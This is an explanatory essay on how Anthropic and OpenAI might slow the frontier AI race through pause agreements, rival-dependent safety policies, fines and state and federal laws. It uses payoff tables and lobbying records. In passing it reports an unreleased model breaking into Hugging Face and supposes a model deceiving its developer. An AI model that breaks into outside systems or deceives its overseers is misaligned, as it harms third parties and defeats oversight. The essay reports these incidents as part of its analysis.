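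In its 2018 Charter, its statement of guiding principles, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

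Under the promise in OpenAI's Charter, the follower leaves the race and in effect offers the leader help instead of money, so the leader no longer has to cut corners to stay ahead. But OpenAI asked for nothing in return, reserved the right to judge who was careful enough, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It's also unclear whether either company has to step aside if both are equally close to AGI. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website, so its status is uncertain, but few people would now expect OpenAI to send its researchers to help Anthropic.

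Anthropic made a different kind of offer in June 2026. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from its research institute, says the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If OpenAI made the same offer and each firm could immediately check the other's compliance, the outcomes of 13 and 1 would disappear from the payoff table. The firms would then choose between slowing together for 10 each and racing together for 4 each.

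The offer is weaker than that in practice. Anthropic made it conditional on verification systems that don't yet exist, and wrote that it "expects" to pause, which isn't a promise. It also wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic explained that this would be hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. A company can make such an offer without expecting to honor it soon. But Anthropic has since delayed a training run without any of these conditions, which makes the offer more believable.

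The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that every state and business would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that nobody could enforce one against a powerful government that refused to comply. This is a serious objection to a worldwide pause, but a weaker one to a deal between two American companies, because the US government could enforce that deal if it chose to. A commentary from the National University of Singapore points out that Anthropic acknowledged a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but didn't propose any. A two-company deal would need the same rules, and firms that agreed to stop without agreeing on when to restart would still have the hardest part left to negotiate.

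A scheme from 2023 goes some way toward supplying those rules. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, tie a pause to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. It would work like this:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
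3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, contains the model, studies why it failed and adds precautions.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step is what makes this a bargain. A developer that stops alone after finding a danger loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If a failed test stops everyone's similar work, honesty costs the developer much less. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers:

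| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | The regulator |

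Supporters of a deal consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it would do more good than a voluntary pause and looks easier to achieve than a law. Under an ordinary contract, a firm could pay the penalty and keep racing, and it would still come out ahead if the penalty were smaller than the 3 it gains by racing. An auditor could at least detect the breach, but the firms would have to trust it with decisions that might cost them billions of dollars.

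Alaga and Schuett also mention that a firm that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause under the scheme in order to catch up, particularly if it can choose its own auditor. To prevent this, the firms would need to agree in advance on which models count as similar and what counts as failing, and the paper leaves both open. Those definitions determine how often the leader has to stop, so the two firms would bargain hardest over them.

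Both companies accepted embedded evaluators in September. If the same people worked inside both firms, they could become mutual auditors, but they would still lack the authority to order a pause. Felstead thinks giving them that authority under linked contracts would carry some antitrust risk, though less than a direct agreement between the firms would.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

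Although the two companies have no formal deal, their safety policies explicitly take rivals' behavior into account. Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if its models became too dangerous for its precautions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Earlier versions of the policy had already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, as an Anthropic employee pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, whose writers at first reacted rather negatively to the change, stresses that Anthropic didn't weaken any precaution already in place.

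Version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes these commitments depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong precautions | Match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it does |
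| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that double the pace of AI progress. The table also doesn't require a delay if Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one comparable rival is careless. Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it has declined to make a binding promise for this case, where one would be most burdensome.

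A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company require less of itself in an area where another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause was apparently still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the older document as the foundation of the company's approach.

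The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's precautions rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with precautions of 5. OpenAI could go down to 6, but not below its rival's 5. Even if the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use OpenAI's 6 as a reason to drop below 5. The condition about overall risk gives less protection, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may seem to add little risk, and every later developer can reason the same way.

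If all of Anthropic's comparable competitors are careful, its policy requires it to keep up with them, while OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards never applies. But one reckless release, even by a developer other than the two leaders, such as Meta or SpaceXAI, could let OpenAI lower its safeguards. If the released model were highly capable, Anthropic would also no longer have to match its careful competitors.

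## The view that a binding law should replace the deal

Supporters of a binding law want to prevent one careless release from loosening everyone else's precautions, which could happen under the two companies' current policies. Amodei supports such a law even though Anthropic has slowed down voluntarily. He wrote that it takes only "the defection of one company" to put the public at risk, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A defection becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. If five developers each had a 95% chance of keeping a promise and decided independently, the chance that all five would keep it would be about 77%.

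### How a penalty changes the best choice

In the original payoff table, a firm gets 3 more by racing than by slowing, whatever its rival does. Now suppose a law requires both firms to slow down. The authorities detect a violation with probability *d* and impose a penalty of *F*, so racing costs a firm *dF* on average. Firm A's payoffs become:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10 | 1 |
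| **A races** | 13 − *dF* | 4 − *dF* |

Slowing is better for A in both columns once *dF* exceeds 3, and the same is true for B. If the authorities catch a tenth of violations, for example, the fine must exceed 30. No fine will deter a firm that can pay at most 100 if the chance of detection is below 3%. When the law works, both firms slow down, each gets 10, and neither pays a fine.

If an accident would bankrupt a firm, liability fails, but a penalty can still work. A regulator can fine the firm for a forbidden training run before anything goes wrong, while the firm still has money.

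A law can also succeed when one firm's lead causes bargaining to fail. In the unequal example, the race was worth 11 to the leader and 1 to the follower, and a shared slowdown was worth 10 to each. The leader refused to slow down unless the follower paid it. A law binds the leader without that payment and raises the firms' combined payoff from 12 to 20. The follower gains 9 and the leader loses 1, so the leader has a reason to oppose the law. Deterring the leader may also take a larger penalty. If racing while the follower obeyed were worth 17 to the leader, the expected penalty would have to exceed 7.

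Legislators can also consider the harm to people outside the two companies, which a bargain between the firms leaves out. However, no legislature has a payoff table from which it could work out the right pace.

### Who keeps the lead

If a law replaces the deal, legislators or a regulator must still decide how fast AI should advance and which company should be ahead while it does. Those were the hardest questions in the negotiation.

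Imagine that the leader's best model scores 110 on some test of capability and the follower's scores 104. Each company improves by 2 points a month, so the follower is three months behind. Here is what four different rules would do over six months:

| Rule | Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 122 | 116 | 3 months behind |
| Both stop | 110 | 104 | 3 months behind when work resumes |
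| Each may improve by 1 point a month | 116 | 110 | 6 months behind at the new speed |
| Neither may exceed 112 | 112 | 112 | Level |

A uniform pause preserves the gap between the two companies. A cap on the most capable models lets the follower catch up, because the leader reaches the cap after one month and has to wait there. Halving both companies' speed leaves the gap at 6 points but doubles the time the follower needs to cover it. So two companies that both want to end the race can still disagree about the law, with the leader asking for a pause and the follower for a cap.

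Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models are close enough that the choice might make little difference between the two companies today. It matters more to Google and Meta, which would gain from a cap. A real pause would also be less neutral than the one in the table, because researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is on hold, as Anthropic's are doing now. The company with better researchers or more computing power for experiments would come out of the pause further ahead.

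The thresholds Altman and Brockman propose are caps that a company can pass once it shows its safeguards are adequate. Under this rule, the lead would go to whichever company satisfied the examiners first. That would give both companies a strong reason to work on safety, provided the examiners were hard to fool.

### From blocking releases to a speed limit

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the proposal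 went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to test its own models, publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. The evaluator would state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Because companies might seek out lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

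Anthropic offered legislators several options for enforcing this. In one, an agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or didn't have enough time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic wanted some of the fines to scale with a company's global revenue but didn't suggest a percentage.

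OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that proposal could not block a deployment. A company could therefore release a model that the evaluator had found dangerous.

Stopping releases doesn't stop a race, because a company can keep an unreleased model and use it to build the next one. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was also unreleased. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that still set a high bar for blocking a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

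Amodei's November essay goes further. He proposes five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as releases.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
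4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh describes the fifth principle as a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This resembles what Altman and Brockman want, and like their plan, it could let a trailing company catch up.

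Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could pass stricter laws. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state law only on the specific matters the federal rules covered, and only if those rules were at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures.

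### What a 60-day wait would do

The speed limit could be the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends. Such a limit looks more urgent than it did in June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, noted that Anthropic had recently said AI was speeding up the company's research enough to cross its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

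Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because the company's researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. In September Amodei hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but on these estimates a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

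To enforce a wait, a regulator has to know exactly which model a company is using and when the waiting period began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a possible method. During training, a developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it wanted to use, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

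Training could continue during the wait, because having to stop would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor could release a named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example to fight a harmful model that was already loose. The hash would prove when the company filed a checkpoint, but not whether someone had secretly used the model before then, so the authorities would still need evaluators or whistleblowers.

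On December 8 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a California bill. From April 2027 the largest developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research, including training. They would also have to wait before using a new model in that research, though they could sell it to customers immediately. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope the bill might provide an extra year or so, an estimate they make "quite optimistically." They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organizations.

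A percentage limit preserves the advantage of the company with more computing power. Suppose one company has 10 units of computing power and another has 8, and each can use at most 30% for research. The first can then use 3 units for research and the second 2.4. The limit is also easiest on a company with many customers, since it would use much of its computing power to serve them anyway.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

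Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter federal bill in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

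During a temporary pause, each company still expects someone to win eventually, so it has reason to prepare for the restart. But if the companies believed that a ban would last, being first to superintelligence would no longer be a prize. The 13 in the payoff table would fall, perhaps below the 10 that each company gets from a shared slowdown, though the companies would still compete to sell ordinary AI products.

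A ban would also spare officials from choosing a speed for AI development, but they would have to decide what counts as superintelligence or a precursor to it. A broad definition would catch models that people already rely on, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. A narrow one would let companies work up to the boundary. If the most dangerous step is the last one before superintelligence, a ban that starts there would still allow most of the race.

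### What the existing laws require

None of the three best-known laws on frontier AI limits how fast a company can develop it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of California's law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The European Union's AI Act applies to a wider range of models and harms than any state law compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

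| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, though regulators can add smaller models |
| Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report the risks of new models | Much the same, and file a statement of ownership | Evaluate models; assess and reduce serious risks; protect the models from theft |
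| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives its purpose as "to create more transparency", and California's law uses almost the same words. Both laws require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but neither requires them to hire any. An Illinois law approved in 2026 does require developers to hire them.

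Most categories of reportable incident in California require death, injury or damage on a huge scale. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the model had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 does more to turn voluntary promises into law, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework violates the statute. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model while it has a significant lead may be a legal duty in California, if the promise is part of its framework. But a developer can change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a firm that wanted to race could do so legally after changing its promise.

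Legislators had considered much larger fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million.

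CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that became law mostly required what the companies were already doing. This gives reason to doubt that a law would impose a pace the companies would not have accepted in a deal.

### What a few months' lead is worth

These fines should be compared with what a company gains by breaking the law. At the end of November, Anthropic's annualized revenue, its recent revenue projected over a full year, was about $81 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about six and a half minutes.

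Europe's maximum fine is more serious. The European Commission gained the power to impose it in August 2026, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. For Anthropic, 3% of $81 billion is about $2.4 billion. The actual limit would be lower, because the Commission uses revenue from the previous financial year, when the fast-growing company earned much less.

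Revenue growth gives a rough value for a three-month lead. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. By late November, about three and a half months after the middle of that quarter, the annual rate had risen by $13 billion, or about $3.7 billion a month. If revenue follows the quality of the models, a company that falls three months behind where it would have been earns about $11 billion less over the following year. If half of that would have gone on computing power and other costs, slowing down costs the company about $5.5 billion in profit, more than twice the largest possible European fine.

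The assumption about costs is a guess, and some of the growth may come from better salesmanship rather than better models. But even if the true value of the lead is half the estimate, about $2.7 billion, it still exceeds the fine. The estimate also leaves out customers who would switch to a rival for good and anything investors would pay for a better chance of winning the race. For scale, 1% of Anthropic's stock market value is $12 billion.

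On the $5.5 billion estimate, a fine would have to reach about 7% of annual revenue to deter the company if detection were certain, and about 14% if the authorities caught half of all violations. A fine that accumulates daily could reach those amounts at a much lower rate. SB 27 would allow a penalty for each day of a violation, set at $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is higher. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage, but at 0.1% of revenue, or $81 million a day, the total would pass $5.5 billion after 68 days.

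The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, a power that may deter a company more than any of these fines. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, a year's exclusion would cost the company about $16 billion in sales. Amodei's plan to let the government block training would work more directly, because a company gains nothing from a training run it can't start.

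### Slow, rigid or mistaken rules

Amodei concedes that Congress may need several years to act and that AI could be transformed in that time. He compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate on safety.

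States have moved faster. California's legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the governor signed it less than nine months later. SB 27 would have to move even faster for its limits to start in April 2027, and Lifland and colleagues worry that even that date is too late. One of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027. The federal government can act within days when it already has the authority. On June 12, 2026, for example, it used an export control order to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. But such an order gives a company little chance to object beforehand.

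A law can also become outdated while still in force. Thresholds based on training computation are especially vulnerable, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. If the computation needed fell by two thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁵ in 2027 and could escape a rule for models above that level. Lifland and colleagues consider this the biggest weakness of SB 27. They expect companies could get around the wait by doing research with smaller new models, which might soon be better than the large old ones the law would let them use.

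Legislators can let a regulator update the rules. Anthropic proposes a yearly review of which developers the law covers and, eventually, thresholds based on what models can do. SB 27 would let a California agency limit the rate of progress in other ways from July 2027. SB 53 only requires a state department to recommend new definitions each year, so the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. A regulator with broad powers can respond faster, but it can also make bigger mistakes, and companies have more reason to try to influence it.

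Regulators are likely to make mistakes because, as Amodei acknowledges, they often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. He asked only for transparency in 2025 because of this dilemma, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough for stronger rules.

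An imperfect rule can still be better than a race. In the original payoff table, the two firms together get 8 from racing and 20 from slowing down, so a clumsy rule would have to waste more than 12 before racing became the better outcome. Someone who agrees with Sacks that the danger is exaggerated would value racing much more highly and tolerate far fewer mistakes by a regulator.

Anthropic's framework includes several protections against error. The agency might have to ask a court to impose penalties, with a faster process for imminent catastrophes, or it might only be able to act on specific violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. These protections make it harder to block a safe model, but also harder to stop a dangerous one in time, since a lawsuit could easily outlast a 60-day wait.

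A regulator's mistakes may be worst for the race when they affect only one company. Wrongly delaying both firms by three months would make the public wait longer for better AI but leave the firms' positions roughly the same, while wrongly delaying only Anthropic would give OpenAI a three-month lead. Anthropic's framework would therefore require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and would let a developer challenge a penalty through a fast court review. The review would have to be very fast, because lifting a ban doesn't restore the months a company has lost.

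## The view that the two leaders would write the rules for themselves

Anthropic's framework proposes which developers a law should cover, what they should test for, who may examine them and how quickly a court should review penalties against companies like Anthropic. Legislators can reject any of this, but few could write an equally detailed alternative, because the companies know far more about how they train and test their models. Some critics therefore think that a law wouldn't end the bargaining between Anthropic and OpenAI, because the two companies would continue it in the legislature, over the wording of the bill.

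A law could even be worth more to the two leaders than a private deal. If they agree privately to slow down, either may cheat, and they can't stop Google or Meta from catching up. A law can also bind their competitors, and the government pays to enforce it. A law that slowed everyone equally would protect the payoff of 10 that each leader gets from a shared slowdown in the original table. A law that slowed smaller rivals more could raise that payoff, but customers would have fewer suppliers.

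### What the critics want instead

Sacks and Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, want open competition. Kahn reported that Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. Sacks wrote of frontier AI that "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Gomez replied to Amodei's September essay in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Gomez thinks the calls for safety look like a disguised scheme to let "market-dominant" companies set the standards for everyone else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards body, which could launch by early 2027.

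Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. His business partner, Marc Andreessen, gave the same amount, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But the network's largest donors also include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which is one of the two companies that critics accuse of wanting to write the rules. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with both companies.

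Karpf wants more regulation than Sacks does, but he doesn't want the companies to design it. He believes Amodei is sincere, but he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He prefers the approach of Lina Khan, who argues that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

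Embedded evaluators are Karpf's main example. They would work beside Anthropic's staff, with similar skills and perhaps a fifth of the pay, so he expects many of them to apply for jobs there. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He thinks the evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

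Amodei has partly answered this objection by also calling on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. From January 2028, Illinois will require annual outside audits of the largest developers, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who hopes to work for Anthropic doesn't yet have a financial interest in it, so the rule doesn't solve the hiring problem Karpf raised.

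Other critics distrust arrangements among the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They still see a place for properly structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. A statute that copied terms the companies had already agreed on would raise much the same concern.

### How a safety rule can protect the leaders

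"You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. This can be true even when the rule costs the leaders money. Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs each developer $40 million a year. Without the rule, a startup would enter the market, earn $30 million a year and take $50 million in profit from each of the two leaders:

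| | Startup's annual profit | Change in each leader's annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $30 million | −$50 million |
| Rule for everyone | Zero, because it stays out | −$40 million |
| Rule that exempts the startup | $30 million | −$90 million |

Applying the rule to everyone leaves each leader $10 million better off than no rule, even if it makes no model safer. With an exemption for the startup, the rule leaves each leader $40 million worse off. A leader that cared only about its profits would therefore support the rule and oppose the exemption.

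The cost matters most to small companies because much of it doesn't depend on a company's size. A cost of $40 million would be 8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only about 0.05% for Anthropic.

Waiting for approval can have a similar effect. Sacks predicts that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting tests. A leader can keep selling its last approved model while it waits, but a startup with no approved model has nothing to sell. If the startup spends $50 million a month on staff and computing power, a three-month wait costs it $150 million before it can start selling.

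Kahn concedes that large companies usually find it easier to comply with rules and have more lobbying power. But San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, and diners are better off with food safety rules. The example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence of how many AI developers would survive, because restaurants are cheaper to open than frontier AI companies.

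The law review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes a stronger case for regulation. It argues that the present structure of the AI market may itself inhibit innovation, and that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust cases brought afterward. If the market already favors a few companies, leaving it alone won't necessarily help their challengers.

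### The dispute over open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI's clearest shared commercial interest is in how the law treats open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the two companies' own. Both companies warn policymakers about these models. According to Axios's summary, Amodei argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI has an open model of its own and says it supports wide access within a national framework, but it hasn't explained how that framework would work. OpenAI also warns about distillation, the training of one model on another's output, which American officials accuse Chinese developers of using to copy American models cheaply.

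Supporters value open models because no single company controls who can use them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares restrictions on these models to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market.

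The safety argument and the commercial advantage are hard to separate. Suppose a regulator tests every powerful model before release and can withdraw any that later proves dangerous. It could withdraw a model that customers reach through Anthropic's servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A careful regulator would therefore want more evidence before allowing an open release. Anthropic would benefit from this stricter standard even if it had never asked for it.

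Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, and he supports testing them as they approach the frontier. In an August post on X, he argued that these models do little to spread power, because whoever has the most chips still benefits most. The law review article also calls open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition. But an imperfect substitute can still hold down prices, and researchers who need to modify a model have few alternatives to open-weight ones.

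### What the companies asked for and what they got

If the two leaders were writing the law together, they would usually back the same bills. They have often backed different ones:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Supported it | Pressed the governor to match California's law | Became law, with lower fines than legislators first passed |
| Illinois SB 3444, a liability shield | Opposed it | Supported it | Legal experts thought it unlikely to pass |
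| Illinois SB 315, with compulsory audits | Supported it | Supported it | Became law in July 2026 |
| Massachusetts safety bill | Wanted independent tests every six months and lawsuits by the attorney general | Endorsed a version with neither | Legislators were still debating it in July |
| Federal law overriding state laws | Only if the federal rules are strong | A central part of its June proposal | Congress has not passed one |

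The sharpest conflict was over who pays after a catastrophe. OpenAI's preferred bill, SB 3444, would have protected a developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would have had to publish a safety plan, though the bill provided no way to enforce it, and would have lost the protection only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

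Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that proving intent would be very hard. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer would pay after a catastrophe, and SB 3444 would have reduced that payment to almost nothing. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which combined public safety plans with liability for certain harms to children.

Three months later Illinois enacted SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois House passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. The law gave Anthropic compulsory audits, which neither California nor New York requires, and gave OpenAI rules that otherwise closely resemble those states' laws. On the day the House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' rules.

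In POLITICO's *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, described getting large states to mirror one another until they have in effect created a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". Tokmakov (2026) writes in *The State AI Law War* that Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last, and notes that state law moved from self-reporting to outside audits in about ten months. The two strategies can produce the same bill, as they did in Illinois, and both companies can accept audits that don't begin until 2028. Some forecasters think AI may well surpass the best human AI researchers before then.

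New York gave each company part of what it wanted. The governor's version brought the maximum fines down much closer to California's, but developers in New York have far less time to report serious incidents than those in California. Other companies also lobbied the governor, so it's unclear how much OpenAI contributed to the lower fines.

The wording of an early law can also shape later ones. California defined a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Illinois and *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, used the same numbers. Anthropic recommended following California's definition in its own framework. A company that helps settle a definition in one state may therefore influence a federal law years later without having to win the argument again.

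### How much the companies spent

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the best informed participants in these debates, but they aren't the biggest lobbyists. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million lobbying the federal government and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

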